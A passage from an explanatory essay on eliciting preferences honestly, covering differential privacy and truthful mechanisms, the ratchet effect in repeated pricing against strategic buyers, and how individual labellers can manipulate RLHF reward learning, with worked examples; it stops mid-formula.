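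Asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily protect privacy. A traveller who would rather not discuss her finances may still say which of two attractions she prefers, and the planner can infer from her answer whether she is on a tight budget. Park and colleagues account for the effort of answering but not for this risk. A user who expects the planner to share its guesses with hotels has a reason to give misleading answers even to harmless-looking questions.

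### Differential privacy

However carefully the elicitor asks its questions, the result may reveal some of the answers. Differential privacy limits this by making the result partly random. Let *M* be the rule that produces the result, and let *t* and *t′* be two sets of answers that differ in only one person's answer. The rule is *ε*-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*t*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*t′*) is in *S*]

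for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results. A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. When *ε* is 0.1, changing one person's answer can't make any result more than 1.105 times as likely.

For example, a city lets residents vote for either a night bus or a cycle lane. Before announcing the winner, it secretly adds a random whole number, positive or negative, to the bus's lead. Zero is the most likely number, and each step away from zero multiplies the probability by *e*^−0.05, or about 0.95. If one resident switches her vote, the lead changes by two, so the probability of either result changes by a factor of at most *e*^0.1. The rule therefore has an *ε* of 0.1.

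Under this rule, an option that leads by 100 votes loses about 0.3% of the time, and one that leads by ten loses about 30% of the time. The noise is the same size however many people vote, so it rarely changes the result in a city, where most leads are large. In a committee of five that splits three to two, the less popular option would win nearly half the time.

### How privacy weakens the motive to lie

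The same guarantee applies to payoffs. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, explain that if payoffs are never negative, changing one person's report can't multiply her average payoff by more than *e*^*ε*. If *ε* is 0.1 and honesty would give her an average of 100, lying can give her at most about 110.5, a gain of about 10.5. This limit holds whatever she wants and whatever the others report, and the elicitor doesn't have to pay anyone.

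The limit also covers what outsiders do with the result. Ghosh and Roth (2011), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, note that taking part can't raise a person's chance of being denied health insurance by more than the same factor. Rothkopf's contractor had to bargain with banks and unions without this protection, because the agency had published the bids themselves.

Groups can gain more than individuals. If *k* people lie together, the factor is *e*^(*kε*), so five people could raise their payoffs by at most 65% when *ε* is 0.1. Using the same answers for several decisions also weakens the guarantee, because the values of *ε* add up.

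### The objection that honesty gains nothing either

Pai and Roth acknowledge an objection by Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz. If no answer can change a person's payoff by much, she gains almost nothing by telling the truth instead of lying. She may answer carelessly, or lie because she cares more about her privacy than about such a small gain.

Adding privacy can even spoil a rule that was strategyproof without it. The *exponential mechanism*, a widely used method by McSherry and Talwar, gives each possible result *r* a score *q*(*r*) and chooses it with a probability proportional to

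exp(*εq*(*r*)/2*Δ*),

where *Δ* is the most that one person's report can change any score. Better results are more likely, but every result is possible. Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, proved that this method isn't truthful for choosing a point on a line when the score measures how close the point is to everyone's ideal.

If the five neighbours choosing a percentage of lawn used this method instead of the median, the one who wants 60% could gain by reporting 80%, because this would make results above 60% more likely and results below it less likely. When *ε* is 0.1, the false report would bring the average result only about a hundredth of a percentage point closer to her ideal, but under the median rule it would gain her nothing. With only five neighbours, the method would also choose the percentage almost at random.

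An elicitor can restore people's reason to answer honestly by holding them to their answers. Pai and Roth describe a company that asks customers how much they would pay for some software and uses the exponential mechanism to set one price for everyone. If everyone who named at least that price must buy the software and no one else can, a customer who exaggerates may have to pay more than it is worth to her, and one who understates may miss a price she would have accepted. The company's revenue is likely to be close to what the best single price would have earned, and the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of customers.

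Payments can remove the remaining incentive to lie. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) adds payments that make honesty exactly the best strategy on average. VCG is the extreme case with no noise. The payments could also reveal people's answers, so the elicitor has to keep each payment confidential and add noise to it.

### People who value privacy itself

A mechanism can be both private and truthful and still fail if people dislike revealing information. Under such a mechanism, people gain nothing by lying but may also lose nothing. Differential privacy reduces what they reveal but doesn't eliminate it. For example, suppose a resident would pay $50 to get the night bus, and her vote has a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding the matter. Voting honestly is then worth half a cent to her. If she would pay a cent to reveal nothing about her opinion, she does better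 to vote at random.

Xiao showed that this problem can arise even with a mechanism that is both truthful and differentially private. He assumed that a person loses no privacy if her answer doesn't depend on her true preference, and that other losses are roughly at least as large as the loss implied by *ε*. Under these assumptions, publishing noisy counts of people's answers may reveal so much that they no longer answer honestly.

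The result depends on the measure of privacy loss. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2012), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, criticise measures that depend on a person's strategy. In their example, Alice asks Bob whether he wants rye or wholewheat bread, and he is equally likely to prefer either. According to one such measure, Bob loses all his privacy if he answers honestly and none if he answers at random. But Alice hears "rye" half the time in both cases, so she can't tell whether he answered honestly.

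*Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2012) avoids this problem by assuming that a person loses little privacy from a result that would have been about equally likely whatever she had reported. When the resident's vote is very unlikely to matter, the expected winner would almost certainly have won anyway, so that result reveals almost nothing about her. Her privacy loss therefore shrinks along with her influence, instead of staying at one cent.

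To see why she now votes honestly, suppose the city has already drawn its random number but kept it secret. If her vote doesn't change the winner, the result and her loss of privacy are the same however she votes. If her vote does change the winner, voting honestly gets her the option she prefers. She should therefore vote honestly if she values getting that option more than any difference in privacy between the two results.

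For example, suppose that what either result reveals can make her better or worse off by at most $200 × *ε*. When *ε* is 0.1, that limit is $20, so what the two results reveal can differ in value to her by at most $40. The night bus is worth $50 to her, so she votes honestly. She also has no reason to stay away, since that could only help the cycle lane.

This works only if the city publishes nothing but the winner, since vote totals would reveal more. It also requires residents to care enough about which option wins. Someone who is indifferent to the outcome but cares what people learn about her may still lie. Chen and colleagues found that payments can solve this problem in some cases.

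Nissim and colleagues make a weaker assumption about privacy but need a way to reward honesty directly. In their example, a publisher asks readers which of its magazines they like best and sends each reader a copy of the one she names. If her favourite is worth at least $2 more to her than any other, and she values the privacy she loses in the poll at $10 × *ε* at most, she does best to name her favourite as long as *ε* is below 0.2.

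Some readers may value their privacy too highly for this to work. The publisher can set a cutoff and ignore the answers of readers who value privacy more than that. Differential privacy still protects those readers, including information about how much they value privacy, but the publisher can't count on them to answer honestly. In a larger poll, the publisher can use a smaller *ε* without losing much accuracy, so it can raise the cutoff and ignore a smaller share of readers.

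If a decision doesn't come with a natural reward, the elicitor can occasionally choose the result at random and hold people to what their answers imply. For example, a company could sometimes sell its software at a random price, as in the BDM mechanism. Lying would then sometimes hurt the buyer, but the random prices would also reduce the company's revenue.

### Buying private data

Researchers could pay people for the privacy they lose. Ghosh and Roth consider a researcher who wants to know how many people in a hospital's records have an embarrassing condition. Patients can't lie about the condition, because the hospital already knows who has it, but they can lie about how much payment they would need for the use of their data. Buying data only from the patients who ask for the least may bias the count, since those with the condition may ask for more.

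Ghosh and Roth's solution is to buy data from nearly everyone. If there are 1,000 patients, the researcher could buy from the 900 who ask for the least and pay each of them the 901st-lowest asking price. As in a Vickrey auction, a patient can't raise her own payment by exaggerating. The researcher counts each of the remaining 100 patients as half a case, which puts the total off by at most 50. The researcher also adds noise to protect the patients who sold their data.

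The price a patient asks for her data can reveal private information. If Alice visits a cancer specialist and then asks for much more, anyone who sees her new price can guess why. Ideally, the researcher would keep the effect of her price differentially private too, and pay her for whatever it reveals. Ghosh and Roth proved that no such scheme can produce a useful estimate if there is no limit on how much patients may value their privacy.

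The proof starts by showing that any useful estimate uses up a minimum amount of privacy. If each patient's privacy loss is her own *ε*, the losses must add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If every patient wanted at least $1 million per unit of *ε*, the researcher would have to pay at least about $290,000. At $1 billion per unit, the minimum would be about $290 million. But if the prices are differentially private, any total payment possible with one set of prices must be possible with every other set. No finite payment is high enough for every set of prices, so the researcher can't promise to compensate everyone.

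The researcher could set a maximum price, but patients who wanted more would drop out, which might again bias the sample. Nissim and colleagues limit how much people may value privacy, which has a similar drawback, but they expect the limit to exclude a shrinking share of people as the population grows.

### Who has to be trusted with the answers

Differential privacy protects people from those who see the result, but someone still has to collect the answers and add the noise. Chen and colleagues assume that a trusted intermediary does this. Critch and Krueger suggest that stakeholders talk privately to an AI system, which would then have the same role. The intermediary sees every answer, so its honesty and security matter a great deal.

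Encrypted computation can replace the intermediary. Participants submit encrypted answers, and the software calculates the result without decrypting them. Nissim and colleagues use this in their magazine poll, where even the publisher doesn't learn which magazine each reader received. They warn that running such a system over a network while preserving the original mechanism's incentives is difficult. Encryption doesn't limit what the result reveals, so they combine it with differential privacy.

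Haupt and Hitzig's *Contextually Private Mechanisms* proposes *contextual privacy*, the idea that the elicitor should learn no more about each person than it needs to work out the result. Letting neighbours take turns choosing vegetable plots satisfies this, since the organiser learns only which plot each of them picked. Ranked lists would also reveal what they thought of the other plots. An ascending auction satisfies it only partly. It hides how much more the winner would have paid, but it reveals the price at which each loser dropped out, even though only the last of these prices affects the result.

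| Method | What it hides | From whom | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | Individual answers | The elicitor and other participants | All the answers, to the intermediary |
| Encrypted computation | Individual answers | Everyone, including whoever runs the system | Whatever the result reveals |
| Contextual privacy | Information that the result doesn't depend on | The elicitor | Information that the result does depend on |
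| Differential privacy | Most of what the result reveals about one person's answer | Anyone who sees the result | All the answers, to whoever adds the noise |

In a small group, the result may reveal individual preferences whatever the elicitor does. If a meeting needs a slot that all four employees accept, and the assistant schedules it for Friday at six, the manager knows that each of them accepted that time. An intermediary or encryption can't hide this. Differential privacy could, but only by choosing the slot largely at random.

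The assistant can at least avoid asking about Friday unnecessarily. It could propose slots in a fixed order, ask all four employees about each one at the same time, and stop at the first that everyone accepts, without telling anyone who refused the earlier ones. If Thursday works, nobody has to reveal whether she could manage Friday. Each employee can plan her answers in advance, so by Conitzer and Sandholm's argument this procedure gives her no more opportunity to manipulate the result than a complete form would. She could still refuse Thursday in the hope of getting a later slot that she prefers, just as she could leave Thursday off a form.

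## Asking the same people repeatedly

The assistant that schedules this month's meeting will probably schedule next month's too. If it keeps a record of who accepted Friday at six, it may propose that slot first next time, so an employee who expects this has a reason to refuse it now. A strategyproof rule doesn't remove this incentive, because it makes honesty the best strategy only for the current decision.

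*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) describes a seller who offers one item a day. Each day the seller sets a price, and a customer drawn from a large pool names the most she would pay. If her figure is at least as high as the price, she gets the item at that price. As in the BDM mechanism, she can't gain that day by lying. But if the seller sets each day's price at whatever would have earned the most from earlier figures, she can lie to lower future prices. A customer who wouldn't pay today's price loses nothing by naming a very low figure, and one who would pay it can name exactly that price instead of her true limit. The seller may end up charging almost nothing.

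### The ratchet effect over two rounds

Suppose a seller offers a customer an item today and an identical one next month. Each is worth $10 to her if she is keen and $4 if she isn't, and the seller thinks the two cases are equally likely. The items cost nothing to supply. The seller can't commit to ignoring what she does today. If she buys at a price above $4, the seller will know she is keen and charge $10 next month. If she refuses, the seller will conclude that she isn't keen and charge $4.

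Let *p* be today's price and *γ* her discount factor, which is what a dollar next month is worth to her today. A keen customer who buys today gains 10 − *p* now and nothing next month. If she refuses, she gains $6 next month, which is worth 6*γ* to her now. She therefore buys today only if

*p* ≤ 10 − 6*γ*.

She would have paid $10 if this had been the only sale. Because of the ratchet effect, she will pay at most $7 when *γ* is 0.5 and $4.60 when it is 0.9.

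The seller gains by learning the customer's value only if she is impatient. A fixed price of $10 would sell only to keen customers and earn the seller $10 on average over the two months. If the customer is impatient, the seller can charge $7 today and use what it learns to set next month's price, earning an average of $3.50 today and $7 next month, or $10.50 in all. If she is patient, the first price has to be $4.60, and the total falls to $9.30. A patient customer who is keen keeps $5.40, whereas a fixed price of $10 would have left her nothing. The seller would like to promise her that fixed price, but she has no reason to believe the promise.

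### Factories, regulated firms and workers

The idea comes from studies of planned economies. Soviet planners tended to base a factory's target on what it had produced the year before, so producing more in one year raised the next year's target. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this "ratchet principle" in a 1980 paper.

Suppose a factory manager gains $100 for each tonne above the target and loses $100 for each tonne below it, and each year's target is the previous year's output. An extra tonne earns the manager $100 now but raises the target by a tonne next year, which costs $100. If the manager's discount factor is 0.9, the extra tonne is worth only $10. If producing it takes effort that the manager values at $20, the manager won't produce it.

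Economists found the same problem in the regulation of private firms. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two-stage models from the 1980s, by Freixas and co-authors and by Laffont and Tirole, in which a firm produces too little in the first stage to avoid a more demanding schedule in the second. In Baron and Besanko's earlier two-period model, the regulator gains nothing by updating the terms if the firm's private information stays the same, because the problem reduces to a one-period one.

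Workers on performance pay may also hold back if they expect their employer to respond to high output by raising quotas or cutting pay. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) tested this in a laboratory experiment in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, and found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated them. An employer that punishes its best workers for their output may lose them to a rival, so workers have less to fear from showing what they can do. Similarly, customers who can easily switch shops have less to fear from revealing their preferences.

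### How a buyer can mislead a learning algorithm

Two rounds are enough to produce the ratchet effect, but software may deal with the same person thousands of times. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies online exchanges that auction advertising space each time someone opens a web page. Advertisers target their bids so precisely that many of these auctions have only one bidder. The seller's revenue then depends entirely on its minimum price, which the advertiser accepts or rejects.

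A repeat buyer can drive down the price if the seller sets it with a standard "no-regret" algorithm, which is a natural choice. Over many rounds, such an algorithm earns almost as much per round as the best fixed price would have earned, given the buyer's actual responses. But an advertiser who values each slot at $0.50 can refuse every price above $0.05. Higher prices then earn nothing, so the algorithm settles at about $0.05. Its guarantee still holds, because no fixed price would have earned more given those refusals. Algorithms that perform better by this measure drop to the low price sooner.

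Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what it could have earned from an honest buyer. If the buyer's value *v* is the same in all *T* rounds, the *strategic regret* is

*Tv* − Σₜ *a*ₜ*p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the price in round *t*, and *a*ₜ is 1 if she buys and 0 if she doesn't. They assume that the seller announces its algorithm in advance and that the buyer responds in whatever way benefits her most. An algorithm succeeds if its average strategic regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

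The buyer's patience matters here as well. A slot in the next round is worth *γ* times as much to her as one now, so her total weight on all rounds is

*T*_*γ* = 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … + *γ*^(*T*−1).

Amin and colleagues call this her horizon. Over many rounds, it is about 10 when *γ* is 0.9 and about 100 when *γ* is 0.99. They argue that advertisers are less patient than sellers, because someone who has just looked at a product is worth reaching now, and an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after its release.

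### A seller that only lowers its price

Their simplest algorithm, *Monotone*, starts at the highest possible price, here $1. After each refusal it multiplies the price by a number *β* slightly below 1, and after a purchase it leaves the price unchanged. Once the buyer starts buying, she does best to continue.

She has to decide how long to wait. Refusing once more costs her the gain from one slot but makes every later slot slightly cheaper. If many rounds remain, she starts buying when the price is no higher than

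*v* / (1 + (1 − *β*)*γ*/(1 − *γ*)).

The table applies this to 10,000 rounds with an advertiser who values each slot at $0.50. The price falls by about 1% after each refusal, the rate Amin and colleagues recommend for this many rounds. An honest buyer facing a fixed price of $0.50 would pay $5,000.

| Buyer's discount factor | Refusals before she buys | Price she then pays | Seller's revenue | Strategic regret |
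|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the future) | 70 | $0.498 | $4,948 | $52 |
| 0.9 | 79 | $0.456 | $4,520 | $480 |
| 0.99 | 139 | $0.251 | $2,473 | $2,527 |
| 0.999 | 310 | $0.046 | $443 | $4,557 |

Amin and colleagues proved that the strategic regret of Monotone is never more than

√*T* (4*vT*_*γ* + 2*v* ln(1/*v*)) + *v*.

For a given buyer, quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the upper bound on average loss per round. The bound is loose, though. When *γ* is 0.9, the bound on regret is about $2,070, more than four times the true figure, and when *γ* is 0.99, it exceeds the $5,000 at stake.

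### The limit on every algorithm

No algorithm can do well against a buyer who is patient enough. Amin and colleagues proved that for any algorithm the seller uses, some buyer can cause strategic regret of at least *T*_*γ*/12. If she doesn't discount the future, *T*_*γ* equals *T*, so the seller loses at least a twelfth of the maximum price per round on average, however long it keeps learning.

The proof turns the repeated sale into a single one, much as the revelation principle does. The seller asks the buyer for her value and works out how someone with that value would have played the whole repeated game. It then picks one round at random, giving more weight to the rounds she cares about more, and applies the price and decision from that round. The buyer has no reason to lie. But no single sale that gives buyers no reason to lie can collect nearly the full value from every possible buyer,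 since those with high values could claim to have low ones, so the repeated sale can't either.

The seller can still learn the buyer's value. If it set prices at random, regardless of her responses, she would answer honestly, and it would soon have a good estimate. But it can't profit from the estimate, because she would change her responses if she knew it meant to use them.

Advertisers seem to behave strategically in practice. Amin and colleagues cite a study of search advertising by Edelman and Ostrovsky, who found evidence of strategic bidding that reduced the seller's revenue.

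### Better pricing algorithms

Monotone loses money even when the buyer is honest, because it starts at a price nobody would pay and spends many rounds lowering it. Small price cuts waste rounds, while large ones can take the price far below the buyer's value. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) proved in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that the worst-case regret of every algorithm that only lowers its price until the first purchase therefore grows at least in proportion to √*T*.

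A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, finds an honest buyer's value much faster. But if a buyer falsely refused a price of $0.50 even once, the seller would conclude that her value was below $0.50 and never charge her more than that.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina discourage false refusals by delaying price cuts. Their algorithm uses a fast search, but whenever the buyer refuses a price, it repeats that price for a set number of rounds before offering a lower one. She has to give up all those slots to benefit from a lie, and if she is impatient, the later savings aren't worth it. With 10,000 rounds, the search needs at most about five refused prices. For the advertiser with a discount factor of 0.9, repeating each refused price for 80 rounds guarantees a strategic regret of at most about $226, compared with the $480 she actually costs the seller under Monotone.

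*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) describes two algorithms whose regret grows only in proportion to log log *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. With logarithms to base 2, log log *T* rises only from 3.7 to 4.7 as the number of rounds goes from 10,000 to 100 million. One algorithm sometimes returns to a price the buyer has refused and then charges even more, which Drutsa thinks may confuse the buyer. The other never lowers its price, so a refusal can at best postpone an increase.

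These methods deal with a single buyer. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) extends them to several buyers by setting a reasonable minimum price for one buyer each round, in turn, and prohibitive minimums for the rest. If slots are worth at most $1 and the discount factor is at most 0.9, a minimum of $10 is prohibitive, because paying it once would cost a buyer more than she could gain from all future slots.

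Offering a choice works better than offering a single price. Suppose the seller knows that a slot is worth between $0.40 and $0.80 to the advertiser. It could offer a certain slot for $0.48 or a 60% chance of one for $0.24. The advertiser prefers the certain slot if her value is above $0.60 and the gamble if it is below, so her choice halves the range, and the seller earns something either way. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) uses menus of this kind, repeating each one for a while and ending all sales if the buyer switches between the options partway through. The resulting regret is at most a constant multiple of *T*_*γ*, which matches the lower bound, so the seller's total loss depends only on how patient the buyer is, however long the sales continue.

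Zuo also proved that, with one buyer and a seller who can commit, the most the seller can earn is the same whether it adjusts prices in response to the buyer's behaviour or asks for her value at the start and fixes a schedule of prices for each answer. Both approaches depend on commitment, because a seller who catches the buyer switching would lose money by carrying out the threat never to sell to her again.

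Buyers can use algorithms too. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) calls bidding software *strategically robust* if a seller can't exploit it to raise average revenue per round above what the best one-off sale would bring. Such software protects an advertiser even if the seller keeps a record of every bid.

### Less careful buyers and other kinds of decision

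Not all real customers plan ahead. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller who can't commit and can't tell which buyers are *sophisticated*, meaning that they consider how their purchases will affect later prices. The rest are *naive* and buy whenever the price is no higher than their value.

With two rounds and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller does well if up to about 63% of buyers are sophisticated. It starts with a high price aimed at naive buyers and then lowers it. If more buyers are sophisticated, it starts low, raises the price later, and earns less. When nearly everyone is sophisticated, adding a few naive buyers reduces its revenue further. A refusal might then come from a naive buyer whose value really is low, so a sophisticated buyer can bluff more convincingly.

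Over an unlimited number of rounds, the effect is the opposite. Earlier work had found that a seller facing only sophisticated, fairly patient buyers might learn nothing and give its goods away. Patel and colleagues found that this no longer happens when some buyers are naive. Even if hardly any are, there are equilibria in which the seller earns a substantial share of what it could have earned with full commitment. Customers who hold back therefore won't necessarily keep prices low for ever.

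Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is unusual. If buyer and seller are equally patient, no pricing policy that responds to a buyer's past purchases earns more than charging the best one-off price in every sale, even if the seller can commit to the policy. But when they considered repeated games with randomly chosen payoffs, the probability that the party setting the policy could profit from learning approached one as the number of possible types grew. Their examples of such settings include road tolls and security patrols. The result is encouraging for an elicitor whose interests only partly conflict with the stakeholders', but random payoffs are a poor guide to a wage negotiation, where one side's gain is usually the other's loss.

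### Promises people can believe

The most direct remedy is to promise not to use people's answers against them. Suppose the seller with two items promises to charge the same price next month whatever the customer does today, and she thinks it will keep this promise with probability *c*. If it breaks the promise, it will charge $10 after a purchase and $4 after a refusal. If she is keen, she will now buy today at any price up to

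10 − 6*γ*(1 − *c*).

When *γ* is 0.9, a promise she thinks is 50% likely to be kept raises her limit from $4.60 to $7.30, and one she fully believes raises it to $10. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) finds that in other settings, too, an elicitor that can commit only partly may still be able to choose a plan under which people reveal their information in every equilibrium, though it may have to settle for less than the best possible result.

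An honest elicitor may find it hard to prove its honesty. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a seller who offers a contract but may break it if a better option comes along, and only she knows how good that option is. Under a standard assumption about how people interpret unexpected offers, even the most reliable seller does no better than if everyone knew her to be the least reliable. Measures therefore help only if they make the least reliable seller more reliable. A penalty large enough to deter the most tempted seller would help more than any number of sincere assurances.

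A customer can check a promise of a fixed price by comparing two bills. A promise to ignore her past behaviour is harder to check, but she can use a new account to ask for a quote, or have a friend who has no history with the seller ask at the same time. She should also find out who would enforce the promise and what the seller would lose by breaking it.

### Learning in some rounds and using the results in others

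Amin and colleagues' second algorithm, *Phased*, is for buyers whose values vary from round to round. The seller learns in some rounds and uses what it has learned in others. For example, in a phase of 1,024 rounds with eight possible prices, the seller might try each price 32 times and then charge the most profitable one for the remaining 768 rounds.

The buyer has no reason to lie in those 768 rounds, because her decisions there don't affect any later price. She may still lie in the first 256 to get a lower price afterwards, but to do so she has to turn down slots she wants. The more rounds the seller uses for testing, the more of these slots she has to turn down and the fewer rounds she has left to benefit from the lower price. This discourages an impatient buyer from lying but doesn't overcome the lower bound for a patient one.

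A stronger version is to learn from one group and apply the results to another. If each buyer appears only once and the price depends only on earlier buyers, honesty is her best strategy. A seller with regular customers could randomly split them in half and set each half's price using the other half's answers. No customer's answer would then affect her own price, as long as the seller never mixed the two sets of data. The halves would have to be large enough to resemble each other.

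Customers can check part of this themselves. If the seller says which rounds are for testing, customers can see whether the price stays the same in the other rounds. If the seller divides customers into two halves, they can ask for a public draw and compare prices within their own half. They would need an outside auditor to confirm which answers the seller used to set each price.

### Deleting or pooling answers

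Deleting answers after each decision would end the ratchet effect if people could be sure the elicitor had done it. In the example with two items, a keen customer would pay up to $10 today if the seller couldn't link the purchase to her next month. But the seller would have to delete what it had inferred from the purchase as well as the record itself, including any label marking her as a keen customer and anything its pricing software had learned from it.

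She can hardly verify this from outside, since a copy may survive anywhere. European data protection law gives her a right to ask what the seller holds about her and get an answer, but she may not be able to tell an incomplete answer from a complete one. She is safer if the seller can't identify her, for example because she pays cash or buys without an account.

Pooling means combining answers before using them. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020) describes how sellers of advertising combine bids for different kinds of slot so that no advertiser's bids have much effect on the minimum price. But the pooled data may give a poor estimate for any particular kind of slot and lead to the wrong price. A stakeholder can ask how large her pool is and check whether everyone in it gets the same terms. If she is the only large customer in a pool of small ones, she still has a reason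 to withhold her preferences.

### Relying on many respondents

When more people answer, each has less influence over her own future terms. If a shop set next month's price at the average of what 1,000 customers said they would pay, a customer who understated her limit by $6 would save less than a cent. Huang and colleagues developed a pricing method for this situation that works if nobody takes part in more than a small fraction of the rounds, or if buyers are impatient.

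Huang and colleagues' method occasionally sets a price at random, which makes it costly, as in the BDM mechanism, to name a figure far from one's true limit. It also adds noise to the prices, using techniques from differential privacy, so that no single bid affects later ones much. A bid can change a later price, which changes the next bids, and so on. Ordinary differential privacy isn't quite enough to limit this whole chain, but Huang and colleagues showed that their method meets a slightly stronger condition that is.

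People may still misstate their answers slightly, but the price only needs to be roughly right. The method can require a lot of data, since the seller needs about 16 times as many rounds to halve the guaranteed average loss. It also requires that customers don't see the results of rounds they didn't take part in. A group of customers could still bring the price down by agreeing to understate their limits.

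This remedy is easiest to check if everyone pays the same published price, because any customer can compare her price with other people's. Personal discounts make checking harder, since the seller could base them on each customer's history.

Four employees who share a scheduling assistant are too few for any of these methods, and the assistant can't learn about their calendars from other people's. But it could draw a new random order of slots each month instead of starting with those that people accepted before. Agreeing to Friday at six would then not make an employee more likely to be asked about it next time, and the team could check this by watching the draw.

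## Learning values from ratings and behaviour

The sellers in repeated auctions watched what buyers bought to learn how much they would pay. Many AI systems similarly learn people's values from which answers people rate highly, which songs they skip or how they work. People who know this can change what a system learns by acting differently.

### How a model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. The developer shows people, known as labellers, pairs of answers and asks which answer in each pair is better. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

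Methods that learn values from labellers' choices usually assume that a labeller who thinks one answer is better by *u* picks it with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ). Under this assumption, her choices show how much she cares as well as which answer she prefers. If she picks the politer answer 95% of the time, she seems to care more about politeness than someone who picks it 60% of the time.

Labellers often disagree, so training has to combine their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite work by Siththaranjan and co-authors showing that standard RLHF in effect combines preferences by Borda scoring, which gives voters reasons to lie.

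### How one labeller can capture the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied methods that estimate each labeller's preferences separately. They describe every possible answer by a list of features and assume a labeller's value for an answer is a weighted sum of those features. One such method, by Zhong and co-authors, estimates each labeller's weights and picks the policy (the model's way of answering) with the highest total value, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

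This example is adapted from their proof that a single labeller can ruin the result. A company has to choose between two styles of answer, which score as follows.

| | Accuracy | Mentions of one product | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Style B | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Ten labellers care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 1. Mara, the eleventh, works for the firm that makes the product and gives mentions of the product a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. If everyone is honest, style A has a total value of 9 and style B has a total value of 0.1.

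The method accepts weights of up to 10. If Mara exaggerates her interest in the product as much as she can, style B's total rises only to 1. But if she pretends to care about bullet points, with a weight of 10, the total rises to 10 and the company chooses style B. Mara gains 0.1, and the other ten lose everything they valued.

Mara can lie without stating any weights, by consistently picking the answer with more bullet points, about 95% of the time even when the difference is only 0.3. If she were honest, she would ignore bullet points. The lie still works when Kleine Buening and colleagues bring style B's true value as close to zero as they like by making its product mentions rarer.

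Labellers can also gain by pretending to dislike what others want. Suppose one labeller values only accuracy and another only warmth. Option A scores 0.5 on both, and option B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, option A wins by 1 to 0.75 in total. If the first pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their weights on warmth cancel out, and option B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. A similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to help the worst-off labeller.

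### The cost of ruling out manipulation

A developer could insist on a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* labellers any such method will sometimes achieve only about 1/*k* of the best possible total value, even with unlimited data.

The proof turns the training problem into an election, to which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. Suppose there are 11 labellers, and each values her favourite option at 1, her second choice at almost 1 and the rest at almost nothing. If the method always follows one labeller, it may choose an option that everyone else ranks last, with a total value of about 1, even though her second choice is everyone else's favourite and has a total value of almost 11. If the method considers only two fixed options, both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

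Choosing a random labeller's favourite doesn't avoid the problem, because it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. If five labellers have different favourites, value a common second choice almost as highly, and value little else, this method achieves only about a fifth of the total value possible.

This is a worst case, and labellers who mostly agree would lose much less. The result also assumes that labellers' preferences could be almost anything, so a method can do better if the developer knows more about the options or the labellers.

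### Taking the median of cautious estimates

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that best fits a labeller's choices. The method surrounds each labeller's estimate with a range of other plausible weights, then takes the median weight across labellers for each feature. This range allows many possible medians, so the method evaluates each policy using the medians that give it the lowest score. It then chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest.

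In the example with 11 labellers, Mara's enthusiasm for bullet points would have no effect, because the other ten give bullet points a weight of about 0 and the median stays near 0 however large her weight is.

The guarantee holds only if the model can adjust each feature independently. The best policy then maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. A labeller who wants more of a feature can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating, because her own weight is already positive.

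This argument fails when features can't be chosen independently. Suppose a model can be accurate or brief, but not both, and three labellers have these weights.

| | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 3 | 4 |
| Quinn | 1 | 2 |
| Rosa | 5 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 2 |

The median weights favour accuracy, but Priya prefers brevity. If she answers as though she does not value accuracy at all, its median weight falls to 1 and the model becomes brief. She would have no reason to lie if the model could be both accurate and brief.

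Even with independent features, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can change whether a median is positive or negative. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a labeller can gain at most

*κ*√(*d*/*n*)

by lying, where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons she answers, and *κ* is larger when those comparisons reveal less about her preferences. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The comparisons have to be informative about every policy the model might adopt, because a lie could push it towards a strange one. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF require good information only about the best policy.

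If everyone is honest, the average value per labeller falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(*d*/*k*) + *κ*\**k*√(*d*/*n*),

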